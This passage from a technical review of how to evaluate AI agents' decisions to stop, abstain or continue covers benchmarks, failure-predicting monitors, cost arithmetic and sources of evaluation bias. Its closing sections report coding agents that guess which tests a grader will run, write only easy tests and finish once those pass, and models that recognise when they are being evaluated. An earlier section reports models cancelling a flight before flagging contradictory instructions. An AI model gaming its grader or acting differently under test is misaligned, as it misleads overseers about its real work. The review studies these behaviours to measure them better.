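To get clean labels, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments for *AgentAbstain*. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the environment or the tools. The agent can complete one task, and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other. Three reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed, so the labels are good but not perfect.

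An agent scores only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the task gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The 17 models scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but it had different weaknesses from Gemini. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the feasible tasks and held back correctly on 65.4% of the others. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%.

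Scores depended heavily on the type of obstacle. They averaged 61% when a tool was missing or broken, 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. Some obstacles appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent received the tool result that revealed the problem but carried on.

Stopping late can also do damage that can't be undone. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Liu and colleagues check whether an agent took an irreversible action, but their scores don't count the steps it used before stopping. Their benchmark also includes risky tasks that the agent could complete but shouldn't without confirmation, so the overall score measures caution as well as how well the agent recognises hopeless tasks.

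### Stopping in time, late or never

Luo, Wen and Wang, in *Agentic Abstention*, do measure timing. They tested 13 agent systems and two harnesses on more than 28,000 tasks, some solvable and some not, in three settings:

- Web shopping, where the request may be ambiguous or the shop may not stock the product.
- Work in a command-line terminal, where the task may depend on something missing, assume something false or contradict itself.
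- Question answering, where the agent can search before it replies and some questions have no answer.

At each turn, the agent should answer if the evidence supports a result, act if it can still reduce its uncertainty, and abstain if the task is infeasible or the missing information can't be recovered. Searching the shop again may therefore be right at the second turn but wrong at the sixth.

Abstention recall is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent abstains. An abstention is timely if the agent abstains as soon as the infeasibility is known, and delayed if it makes unnecessary tool calls first. An agent that doesn't abstain from an infeasible task within its interaction budget fails the task. On solvable tasks, any abstention counts as over-abstention.

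In web shopping, the strongest baseline abstained on 83.2% of infeasible requests (overall recall) and did so in time on 26.7% (timely recall). It abstained late on about 56% and never on about 17%. In the terminal, the best timely recall with GPT-5.4-mini was 21.6%, and the model behaved differently in different harnesses. No group of models reached an average timely recall of 40% in any setting.

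Agents often gave up late when a product or a prerequisite was missing, because they could discover this only by looking. Larger models eventually abstained on more of the infeasible tasks, but not necessarily sooner. Reasoning could raise early recall but sometimes lowered overall recall.

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve timing through context engineering, which changes what a model reads and leaves the model itself alone. Their method, CONVOLVE, has three steps:

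1. It runs agents on WebShop and looks through each complete run for the evidence that made abstaining the right choice.
2. It condenses the lessons into a short playbook.
3. It adds the playbook to the agent's context in later runs.

A playbook based on 20 runs raised timely recall in web shopping from 26.7% to 57.4%, and overall recall from 83.2% to 100%. Lessons from smaller models also helped larger ones. However, an agent that abstained on every task would also have 100% recall, so the gain is worthwhile only if the agent still completes the solvable tasks. Both the lessons and the gains come from WebShop, so they don't show that the agent would recognise a hopeless task in a terminal.

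### Asking agents to predict their own failure

When a task is possible but too hard for the agent, an evaluator can test whether the agent predicts its own failure. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs and then replayed each one turn by turn. At every turn except the last, they asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". Because they asked only after the run was over, the questions couldn't influence the agent's work.

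Researchers tested five models in four environments: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), a search task, SWE-bench, and a business simulation that involves managing cash, time and warehouse space.

"Impossible" counts as the correct answer whenever the recorded run didn't succeed within its budget, even if the task could be solved. In Sokoban, a player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box stuck in the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. But a run that wandered around a solvable puzzle until its tokens ran out is also labeled "impossible".

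On failing runs, models that had used 60% of the budget still said more than 70% of the time that they could finish. This rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In every combination of model and environment, the models also underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them.

The 70% figure shows poor judgement only if a better forecast was possible. Suppose 100 runs look alike at that point and 70 of them will succeed. The best answer is then "feasible" for all 100, even though it will be wrong for the 30 that fail.

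Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on labelled examples from a simpler, one-box version of Sokoban, and the share of positions it classified correctly rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format, but the result is some evidence that the record contained the information needed for a good forecast, at least for this puzzle.

They then calculated what would happen if the harness ended a run at the first "impossible". This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied widely between environments:

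| Share of failing runs' tokens saved | Search | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% |

Most of the search runs were too short for stopping early to save anything. Because the warehouse runs had no natural success or failure, the experimenters set the cash target and the budgets afterwards so that half of the runs met them. The large savings there may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

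Even a low rate of false alarms can end many successful runs. GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" in 13.8% of its warehouse forecasts, or 176 times. Each run has ten forecasts, so the 176 errors must be spread over at least 18 of the 64 runs that met their targets. A single error is enough to end a run, so the harness would have ended at least 28% of the successful runs.

### A small outside model that predicts failure

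A separate monitor can make the forecast for the agent. *AgentStop*, by Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), describes such a monitor for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed run drains the battery. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 18.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each failed attempt used about 3 watt-hours, twice as much as a successful one.

The monitor is a set of decision trees, which take almost no energy to run. It uses three kinds of signal from each step so far:

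- The ten lowest token probabilities. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token it chooses, and very low values suggest that it was unsure.
- The number of tokens the agent wrote, since a long text may mean that it is struggling.
- The overlap between the agent's text in consecutive steps, which is high when it repeats itself.

To train the monitor, Pham and colleagues let the agent run to the end on a set of benchmark tasks and labelled each run a success or a failure. They trained a separate monitor for every combination of agent, task type and step. The monitor checks a run once, after a chosen step, and ends the run if success looks too unlikely.

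| Tasks | Step of the check | Reduction in wasted energy | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, questions that need several documents | 5 | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| SimpleQA, questions that need one document | 3 or 4 | 25% | Under 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 18% to 19% | Under 5% |

Wasted energy here means the energy used by failed runs, including runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them, so a monitor that stops runs too early can increase waste. Pham and colleagues found these savings by trying many thresholds on recorded runs, so a threshold fixed in advance might save less.

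On FRAMES, using the monitor worked better than letting the agent decide when to give up. When the agent had a tool for giving up, it wasted 17.1% less energy but lost 6.5% of its successes. Asking it to reason concisely reduced wasted energy by 17.5% and successes by 3.3%.

It is less clear whether the saving is worth the lost answers. On the 668 FRAMES questions, the monitor cut waste by 19.7 watt-hours and lost about 7 correct answers, so it saved about 3 watt-hours for each answer lost. That is less than a tenth of a cent of electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 3% to 6% of a typical laptop battery, which could matter when the laptop is running on battery but hardly when it is plugged in.

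The monitor has to be rebuilt for each model. It did no better than chance on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and a monitor trained on one of the two models didn't work on the other. It also needs token probabilities, which the operator of a closed model may not reveal.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) later adapted AgentStop to check every step and tested it on coding runs of Qwen3.6-27B. With thresholds set to end about 5% of successful runs, it saved 12.5% of all tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, so AgentStop's other signals added little. Their own monitor, a small language model that reads the agent's recent thoughts, actions and tool results, saved 20.4%. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because they modified the competing method themselves.

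### When ending runs early pays

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 70 would succeed. Halfway through each run, a monitor decides whether to end it. It ends 18 of the 30 runs that would have failed and 7 of the 70 that would have succeeded. An ended run counts as a failure.

The monitor saves half a dollar on each of 25 runs, or $12.50, and loses 7 successes. It therefore pays only if

V < $12.50 / 7 ≈ $1.79

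The limit also follows from the stopping rule for a single run. Of the 25 runs that the monitor ends, 28% would have succeeded. Finishing one costs another $0.50, which is worth paying if 28% of V, the value of a success, is more than $0.50. V must therefore be more than $1.79. If a success is worth $20, the monitor should end a run only if its chance of success is below 2.5%.

Few users would benefit from this monitor, because it is the best option only for those who value a success at between $1.39 and $1.79. With the monitor, the agent produces 63 successes for $87.50, or $1.39 each, so users who value a success at less than that would do better not to run the agent at all. If each check cost 5 cents, the upper limit would fall to $1.07 and the monitor would be useless to everyone.

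The balance changes if most runs are hopeless. Suppose the monitor still ends 60% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, but only 20 of the 100 runs would succeed. It ends 48 failing runs and 2 successful ones, which saves $25 and raises the limit to $12.50 per success. A monitor that saves money in tests on hard tasks may therefore lose money on easy ones, even if it predicts failure just as well.

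The potential saving is large, since abandoning failing runs made up almost half of the widest hindsight bound that Yang and colleagues calculated for their main model. But it is hard to identify those runs without also stopping too many that would have succeeded. One approach is to fix the share of successful runs that must survive and then save as much computation as possible. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with monitors that read the model's internal activations after each early round. With the target set at 90%, several checks in a row saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. But the monitor in the example also keeps 90% of successful runs, so meeting such a target doesn't guarantee that a monitor is worth using.

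### Why accuracy can't rank monitors

The monitor in the example makes the right decision on 81 of the 100 runs. It ends 18 failing runs and lets 63 successful ones continue. The table compares it with three alternatives on the same runs.

| Failing runs ended | Successful runs ended | Accuracy | Money saved | Net gain if a success is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7 | 81% | $12.50 | −$22.50 |
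| 11 | 0 | 81% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 76% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 70% | $0 | $0 |

Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, but stopping a good run here costs the user a $5 success, while failing to stop a bad one wastes only $0.50. As a result, two monitors with the same accuracy differ in value by $28. The monitor with 76% accuracy is also better than the original one for any user who values a success at more than $1.36, which includes everyone for whom the agent is worth running.

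Accuracy also doesn't account for the cost of running the monitor. *StopLoss* measures how well a monitor ranks runs with the AUC, the probability that it gives a failing run a higher failure score than a successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC in the study, 0.747, when it monitored runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It would have ended 32.3% of the failing runs and kept 95.7% of the successful ones. But its checks cost $127 over 425 runs, and the total cost per success rose by 34.7%. The small monitor that *StopLoss* proposes had an AUC of only 0.561 on the same runs and ended none of the failing ones, but it did better on cost per success, which rose by only 0.2%.

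Cost per success is a better measure than accuracy, but it can also be misleading. In the worked example, it falls from $1.43 to $1.39, even though the monitor leaves a user who values a success at $5 worse off by $22.50. The same may be true of the small monitor's results on 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor lowered the cost per success by 24.2% but ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. These figures imply that the monitor pays off only if a success is worth less than about 1.6 times the agent's original cost per success. On SWE-bench Verified, the same monitor lowered the cost per success by just 4.5% but lost only 3 of 306 successes, so it pays off if a success is worth up to about 5.5 times the original cost.

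A false alarm does less harm if the harness then tries again. Wang and colleagues started a new run after every alarm and let the new agent inspect, use or discard the code changes from the old one. Because the new run could still complete a task whose first run had been wrongly stopped, they could use a threshold that ended about 25% of runs that would have succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, but only to 66.8% when the new run started without the old changes. Used this way, the monitor no longer saves money. Even with a stricter threshold that ended about 10% of runs that would have succeeded, token use rose by 20.5% to 36.9% across three models, while the number of successes rose by 3 to 4 per 100 tasks.

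## What can make these comparisons misleading

Replays, forced continuations and failure monitors all compare where an agent stopped with where it could have stopped instead. More runs make these comparisons more precise but don't remove bias. Eight sources of bias matter most, and an evaluator can address each one.

### The message to continue is itself information

An agent that tries to finish and finds that the run continues may infer that someone has rejected its work. It may then change a correct patch for that reason alone, and the evaluator would attribute any damage to working longer.

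*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured how much the wording of a follow-up matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly, and then received one of several messages that contained no new facts.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers broken | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but change the answer only if sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
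| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| That's correct, please answer again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |

An evaluator who used the last message would conclude that reviewing an answer halves the success rate, and that the model was right to stop. The first message isn't neutral either, because it discourages changes. A message can also bias the result in favour of continuing if it reveals information only the grader should have. Across 27 paraphrases, the model corrected an average of 2.6% of the 200 answers after messages that named no answer, and 27.5% after messages that named the correct one.

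Qwen2.5-7B is small and had no tools, so an agent that can run tests may react differently. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna, and used a neutral request to double-check as the baseline for every kind of pressure. They separate a model's readiness to give in from its ability to tell when it should:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

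H is how often the model gives in when the user is right, and F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve.

The same measure, d′, also applies to refused stops, where the harness returns control to an agent that has tried to stop. Suppose an agent changes 20% of its wrong patches and 6% of its correct ones when the harness returns control without comment, and 50% and 24% when the harness adds a message that the work is unsatisfactory. In both cases d′ is 0.71, so the message made the agent more likely to edit but no better at choosing which patches to edit.

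In the experiment, only the GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at discriminating. Stronger wording added little. In a separate customer-support task, five models never changed an account for an unverified user, although some of them readily abandoned correct answers. An evaluator therefore can't use a question-answering test to predict how a coding agent will react when its attempt to stop is refused.

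A small average effect can hide many changed decisions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether models ask for missing preferences, relax impossible constraints or just act. It compares a neutral instruction with a reminder that asking and relaxing are allowed. The reminder turned 16 of Astra's wrong decisions into right ones and 12 right ones into wrong ones. For Claude, the numbers were 47 and 37.

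Models also differ in which way a prompt pushes them. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes and paid to look inside. In some rounds, the game suggested another basket after the player had chosen, much as a harness might reopen a finished task. People switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, even to worse baskets, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time. All eight models are now old, but their differences suggest that no standard correction would work for every agent.

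Evaluators can randomly assign different versions of the message, including one that returns control to the agent without comment and one that truthfully says every run gets the same message regardless of its quality. They can also add a control condition in which the agent receives the message and must resubmit in its next reply. If a patch breaks in this condition, the message caused it, and the extra work accounts for the rest of the difference.

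### Long and short runs differ in more than length

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed coding runs are longer on average than successful ones, and suggests that stopping early could reduce wasted computation. But hard tasks cause both long runs and failures, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra steps were useless.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones across different tasks for the same agent, but shorter across different agents on the same task. Comparing agents on the same task removes differences in difficulty but introduces differences in skill.

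An invented example shows how both results can arise from the same data:

| Agent | Task | Steps in every run | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 30 | 95 |
| Careful | Hard | 60 | 50 |
| Hasty | Easy | 15 | 85 |
| Hasty | Hard | 45 | 20 |

The careful agent's failed runs average 57 steps and its successful runs average 40, because most of its failures are on the hard task. Across all agents' runs on the hard task, failed runs average 51 steps and successful runs average 56, because the careful agent works longer and succeeds more often. We can't tell from either comparison whether a 61st step would help the careful agent.

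Even comparing runs of the same task by the same agent can mislead. Yang and colleagues looked at pairs of such runs in which one succeeded and one failed, and found that the successful run cost more in only 36% to 58% of pairs, depending on the set of tasks. But an early wrong turn may explain both the cost and the failure, as it may for Bai and colleagues' expensive runs. The same objections apply to the correlation between running time and score in PostTrainBench.

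The evaluator can correct for this by deciding which runs continue, rather than leaving that choice to the agent. If the harness accepts or refuses each stop at random, the stopped and continued runs have the same mix of tasks and skill on average. Copies from one checkpoint match even more closely, which is why Lyu and colleagues tried every combination of resources on the same failed work. The result still applies only to runs in which the agent chose to stop, not to those that ran out of budget first.

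### A lucky continuation doesn't make the stop wrong

Suppose an agent has reported that it can't fix the leap-year bug. Another $3 of work would have a 10% chance of producing a correct patch, which would be worth $20. That work would return $2 on average, $1 less than it costs, so the agent was right to stop.

If the evaluator makes the agent continue once and it succeeds, the stop seems to have cost the user $17. That is hindsight regret, the amount by which the better outcome beat the chosen one. It differs from the loss due to a bad decision, which depends on what the agent could expect when it stopped. If X is the net payoff from continuing,

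average hindsight regret = E[max(0, X)] = 0.10 × $17 = $1.70

decision loss = max(0, E[X]) = max(0, −$1) = $0

On average, hindsight regret is at least as large as decision loss, because it counts every case where continuing would have turned out well by luck and ignores the cases where it would have turned out badly. Ranking agents by hindsight regret would therefore penalise an agent for stopping correctly on difficult tasks.

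A single continuation can also hide a mistaken decision to stop. If a success were worth $50, continuing would gain $2 on average, so the agent should have continued. But nine out of ten continuations would still fail, so running only one would usually make stopping look right.

Running several continuations from each checkpoint helps only if the evaluator uses the share that succeed. In this example, stopping was correct because the true success rate of 10% is below the break-even rate of $3 / $20, or 15%. Yet with 20 continuations, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. An evaluator would need about 360 continuations from a single checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15%. Evaluators can therefore rarely judge an individual stop, but they can judge an agent's stops on average.

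An average repair rate can hide large differences between stops. A 10% rate could mean that a fifth of the stops have a 50% chance of repair and the rest have none. Continuing from the promising stops would then return $10 for every $3 spent. Successes would cluster at a few checkpoints, but an evaluator can see this only by running at least two continuations from each checkpoint. Stopping at the promising checkpoints was a bad decision only if the agent could have distinguished them from the hopeless ones. To test this, the evaluator can try to predict repairs on new tasks using only the record up to the stop.

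The choice between more checkpoints and more copies follows from the variance of the average result:

variance = (B + W / n) / m

- m is the number of checkpoints and n is the number of continuations from each.
- B is the variance of the true success rate between checkpoints.
- W is the average variance between continuations from the same checkpoint.

In the mixed case, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. If an original run costs $5 and a continuation $3, the most precise estimate of the average for a given budget comes from n = √(5W / 3B), or about 1.4 copies per checkpoint. One or two copies are therefore enough, and the rest of the budget should go to new checkpoints. Lyu and colleagues made three to five attempts under each condition. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling checkpoints, because treating five attempts at one failure as five separate failures would make the estimate look too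 precise.

### Repeated scoring finds false successes

Hidden tests sometimes pass wrong work. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of wrong results and the evaluator scores a hopeless run at 20 points, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the errors are independent. Of 100 hopeless runs, about 64 would seem to have succeeded at some point, compared with 5 if the evaluator had scored each run once. In a forced continuation, counting any later pass as a repair makes extra work look too useful. In a replay, the same mistake puts the first correct patch too early and exaggerates what an earlier stop could have saved.

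Errors on successive patches are rarely independent. Most tests give the same result if the patch hasn't changed, so Yang and colleagues scored each distinct patch once and reused the result. If the 20 points contain only four distinct patches, the chance of a false success is at most 19% under the same assumptions. When errors come from tests that pass or fail at random, requiring two passes reduces the chance of a false success from the original 64% to about 5%, but a second pass doesn't help if the tests never check the year 2100.

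The safest approach is to choose the scoring points in advance and score the stop and the continuation equally often. Suppose the grader wrongly passes a share a of wrong results and wrongly fails a share b of correct ones. If the true success rate is q, the observed rate is

a + (1 − a − b) · q

When the evaluator subtracts one observed rate from the other, the constant a, the grader's false positive rate, cancels. If a is 5% and the false negative rate b is zero, a true gain of 2 percentage points appears as 1.9 points, so the grader's errors barely affect the comparison.

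Grading errors matter more if their rate changes between the two results. Tran's automatic scoring accepted any answer that contained the correct one, including "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer was Edward Hopper. By this method, Mistral-7B repaired 71% of its persistent errors after a note supplied the correct answer. When a model graded the full answers, the figure was 25%. Coding agents could create a similar problem if they spend their extra time adjusting a patch until weak tests pass. A second grader that the agent hasn't been able to optimise for, such as a person who reviews a sample from both groups, can reveal the change in error rate.

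### A checkpoint doesn't save everything

A forced continuation should begin exactly where the agent stopped, but checkpoint software may restore only part of that situation. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, saves checkpoints mainly so that a long run can recover from a crash. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes what it keeps:

| Part of the run | After Inspect resumes it |
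|---|---|
| Messages and other state that the agent has registered | Back in place |
| Files in the home directory, or in folders the evaluator has listed | Back in place, except cache folders |
| Event history and Inspect's own stored data | Back in place |
| Totals for tokens, cost, turns and time | Back in place, without counting the downtime |
| Limits that apply to only part of a run | Start again |
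| Files in other folders | Missing, unless they came with the original environment |
| Running programs, open connections and memory | Missing |
| Emails sent, orders placed and other outside effects | Still there, whatever the checkpoint |

If an agent had a database server running, it would have to start it again after the environment is restored, which uses steps and makes continuing look less worthwhile. Restoring the environment can also make continuing look better, for instance by clearing a frozen program. Outside services can bias the comparison in either direction, depending on the task. An email that the agent sent after the checkpoint stays sent, and two copies of the agent that use the same shop account may find each other's orders.

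Websites and share prices change during the downtime, even though Inspect leaves it out of the run's time limit. The model provider's cache may also expire. If the context holds 100,000 tokens, reading it again costs $0.03 at the cached price used earlier and $0.30 at the full price. The experiment therefore adds $0.27 to what continuing would otherwise have cost.

Inspect's default settings don't suit forced continuation. Inspect saves a checkpoint at the end of a turn once another 500,000 tokens have been used, so the latest checkpoint may be from well before the agent tried to stop. It also deletes checkpoints when an evaluation succeeds, and if a run crashes after the agent has finished, it repeats only the scoring. An evaluator therefore has to save a checkpoint when the agent tries to stop, before the harness marks the run as finished, and configure Inspect to keep it.

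If the evaluator needs only one continuation, leaving the environment running and scoring a copy of the files is simpler. If the evaluator needs several copies, a sham restoration can measure the damage that restoring causes. The evaluator saves and restores some runs at an ordinary step, then compares them with uninterrupted runs. The evaluator should also decide in advance how close a match is acceptable. For example, Tran required a similarity of 0.95 in an experiment on recreating a model's internal activations from its recorded answer. The similarity was 0.81, so Tran drew no conclusion from that experiment.

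Discarding runs that fail to restore can also bias the comparison. Inspect will not resume a run if the agent has created certain special files in a saved folder, such as named pipes, which pass data between programs. Agents create these files on only some tasks, so an evaluator should report how many runs failed to restore and on which tasks.

### The scoring convention can reverse the result

Yang and colleagues discovered that their own scoring had favoured early stops. In Git, the tool most software projects use to track changes, staging an edit marks it for the next saved version. They had recorded each patch by comparing the working files with the staged ones. After an agent staged all its edits, the two were identical, so the recorded patch was empty and the hidden tests ran on the unrepaired program and failed.

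If the agent staged its edits late in the run, the scoring could leave them out and count the final patch as a failure, even though an identical earlier patch counted as correct. Stopping early then appeared to prevent a failure that was only a scoring error. Yang and colleagues found 107 affected runs in their original audit and rescored them with the staged edits included.

The last-pass rule was one that benefited from the error. It lets the agent finish, but if the agent changed its patch after its tests last passed, the rule submits the version that passed. The table shows how the correction changed the results for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent.

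| Comparison with running to the end | Change in success rate, original scoring | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass rule, new tasks | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Twice-passed rule, 386 further runs | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Last-pass rule, seven other projects | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| Last-pass rule, 386 further runs | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Agent retrained to stop, 256 tasks | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The correction raised the success rate of finished runs on the seven other projects from 64.1% to 67.3%. This 3.2-point rise equals the whole apparent gain from the last-pass rule, and Yang and colleagues withdrew the claim that the rule helps this agent.

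Agreement between graders is evidence only about the steps they don't share. The official SWE-bench software's scores matched the local ones, but this check didn't catch the mistake because the software had received the same incomplete patches.

Yang and colleagues also tried scoring the patch file that the agent submits. On 178 tasks, this lowered the original agent's success rate by 3.7 points but left the retrained agent's unchanged. The retrained agent seldom wrote a patch file, so the evaluators mostly scored its working files instead. This way of scoring would, by itself, have given the retrained agent a 3.7-point gain over the original. The corrected method still leaves out newly created files and some partly staged changes, so these results may change again.

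An evaluator can prevent most such errors by comparing every patch with the project's original state and including staged, unstaged and new files. Running a known correct fix through the scoring software in each of those forms also helps. If a run's patch disappears between the last step and the submission, the run is worth checking by hand.

### Agents may stop differently when they suspect a test

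Most experiments use benchmark tasks, but users care about how agents stop in ordinary work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adapts its behaviour to them. The grader can be part of training, part of an evaluation, or a monitor during deployment. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intent, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

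*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes how this could cause early stops. While training and evaluating coding agents, Fu saw agents reason about which tests the grader would probably run, write a few easy tests and finish as soon as those passed. The agents didn't tamper with the grader, so monitoring for cheating wouldn't detect the problem. In the leap-year task, such an agent might test only 2024 and submit. Fu gives no counts, and the agents may have stopped early for reasons other than their guesses about the grader.

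Fu also summarises figures from AI developers on how often models recognise tests. In one OpenAI training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%, but the model never mentioned it on capability tests. In conversations chosen to represent ordinary use, GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of cases and GPT-5.1 in about 4%. These figures don't measure stopping, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. They make it plausible that models behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, but the size of any difference is unknown.

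An agent that expects a thorough grader may check its work more carefully in a test than it would for a user, so the test would miss early stops that happen in practice. An agent may instead stop sooner in a test because it expects a shallow grader. If training against shallow graders has taught the agent to stop early everywhere, its timing in the test will match its timing in real use, but an equally shallow hidden test would pass the unfinished work.

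Runs in which the agent mentions a test also differ in their tasks from runs in which it doesn't, so comparing them won't show how expecting a test affects when the agent stops. An evaluator can instead keep the user's request the same and tell agents, at random, either that a few basic tests will decide the result or that thorough tests will. If the agents told to expect basic tests stop earlier, their stops depend partly on the grader. Scoring both groups with the same thorough tests shows how much stopping earlier lowers their scores.

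This experiment measures how sensitive an agent is to a stated grader, but not whether it infers that it is being graded when nobody mentions a grader. To measure that, evaluators need to give the agent tasks from real use, with the original files and wording, and compare its stops with those recorded in ordinary work. Few users would repeatedly refuse to let an agent stop, so doing this may reveal the test. The first refused stop is therefore more realistic than later ones.

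### Limits and prices can decide the verdict

Evaluators have to limit how long a resumed agent can continue, and the limit they choose can determine whether continuing seems worthwhile. Suppose an evaluator resumes agents that have given up, each resumed copy uses its full allowance, and a success is worth $20.

| Allowance per copy | Repaired by then | Value of the repairs per copy | Net gain |
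|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| $2 | 12% | $2.40 | $0.40 |
| $4 | 15% | $3.00 | −$1.00 |

An evaluator who tested only a $1 allowance would find no benefit, one who tested $2 would call the stops premature, and one who tested $4 would call them correct. All three would have measured accurately, so evaluators should report the whole curve rather than base the verdict on one allowance. An evaluator who wants to find the best allowance should choose it using one set of tasks and test it on another.

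Step and context limits on the original runs can bias a replay in favour of stopping early. Gemma-4-26B-A4B often ran until it hit one of these limits. Yang and colleagues replayed its runs with a rule that submitted the agent's patch after the first successful check, counting the agent's own scripts as checks. The success rate rose by 2.2 points, partly because the rule submitted work that the agent would otherwise not have submitted. Under the same rule, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate fell by 8.7 points. Evaluators can also score the patch that the agent had when it reached the limit, to separate the benefit of better timing from the benefit of submitting unfinished runs.

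Assumed prices can have an even larger effect. Yang and colleagues combined early stopping with a method that removes old tool results from the context. The combination saved 33.2% when cached tokens cost as much as new ones, but only 3.5% when they cost a tenth as much. At that lower price, early stopping alone, with the last-pass rule, saved 21.8%. Removing text changes the context, so the provider can't reuse its cache. For example, halving a cached context of 100,000 tokens leaves 50,000 tokens to process at full price. This costs half as much as keeping the whole context if cached tokens have no discount, but five times as much if they cost a tenth of the full price.

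The best stopping point also depends on how much a success is worth. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, on the 115 new tasks from the two original projects, stopping at the first passing test was best if a success was worth up to about $0.90, with tokens priced at $3 per million. If a success was worth $30, running to the end was best. On another 178 tasks, stopping at the first pass was best at every value between $0.30 and $30. Yang and colleagues chose these stopping points on the same runs they used to score them, so they aren't rules to adopt. Reporting success rates and resource use separately avoids tying the conclusion to one set of prices.

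### A compact design

The following experiment tests whether an agent stops too soon and deals with most of these problems at moderate cost:

1. Before starting, the evaluator fixes the tasks, the definition of a patch, the scoring points and the rules for excluding runs.
2. The agent works under its normal instructions on tasks drawn from real use. When it first tries to stop, the harness saves a checkpoint. The sample includes 200 such stops, whether or not the work is correct.
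3. From each checkpoint, the harness starts four continuations with up to $2 of further work. Two begin with a silent return of control and two with a neutral message.
4. Two more copies receive the same neutral message but have to resubmit in their next reply. A few further runs go through a sham restoration at an ordinary step.
5. Hidden tests score the work at the original stop and after another $0.50, $1 and $2, and a person checks a random sample of passes from each point.
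6. The evaluator averages the results within each checkpoint and calculates the uncertainty by resampling tasks. The report gives repairs, breakages and costs separately, for each message and each scoring point.
7. On separate runs, the evaluator varies the description of the grader and records when the agent stops.

If the original runs cost $1 each and each resubmission costs 5 cents, steps 2 to 4 cost about $1,820, excluding the sham restorations. Suppose that spending another $1 on each continuation turns 6% of them from failure to success and 4% from success to failure. The standard error of this 2-point gain would be between 1.1 and 2.2 points, depending on how much the checkpoints differ. If a success is worth $20, the extra dollar pays for itself only if the gain is at least 5 points. Even with the smallest standard error, the experiment could barely distinguish a 2-point gain from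 the break-even point, and a close decision would need more tasks.

Some problems would remain. Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email or return a live website to its earlier state, so tasks that use email or live websites need simulated services, which may make the agent more likely to suspect a test. Human reviewers can miss the same faults as the hidden tests. The design also can't show what an agent would have done if it had been certain that nobody was evaluating it.
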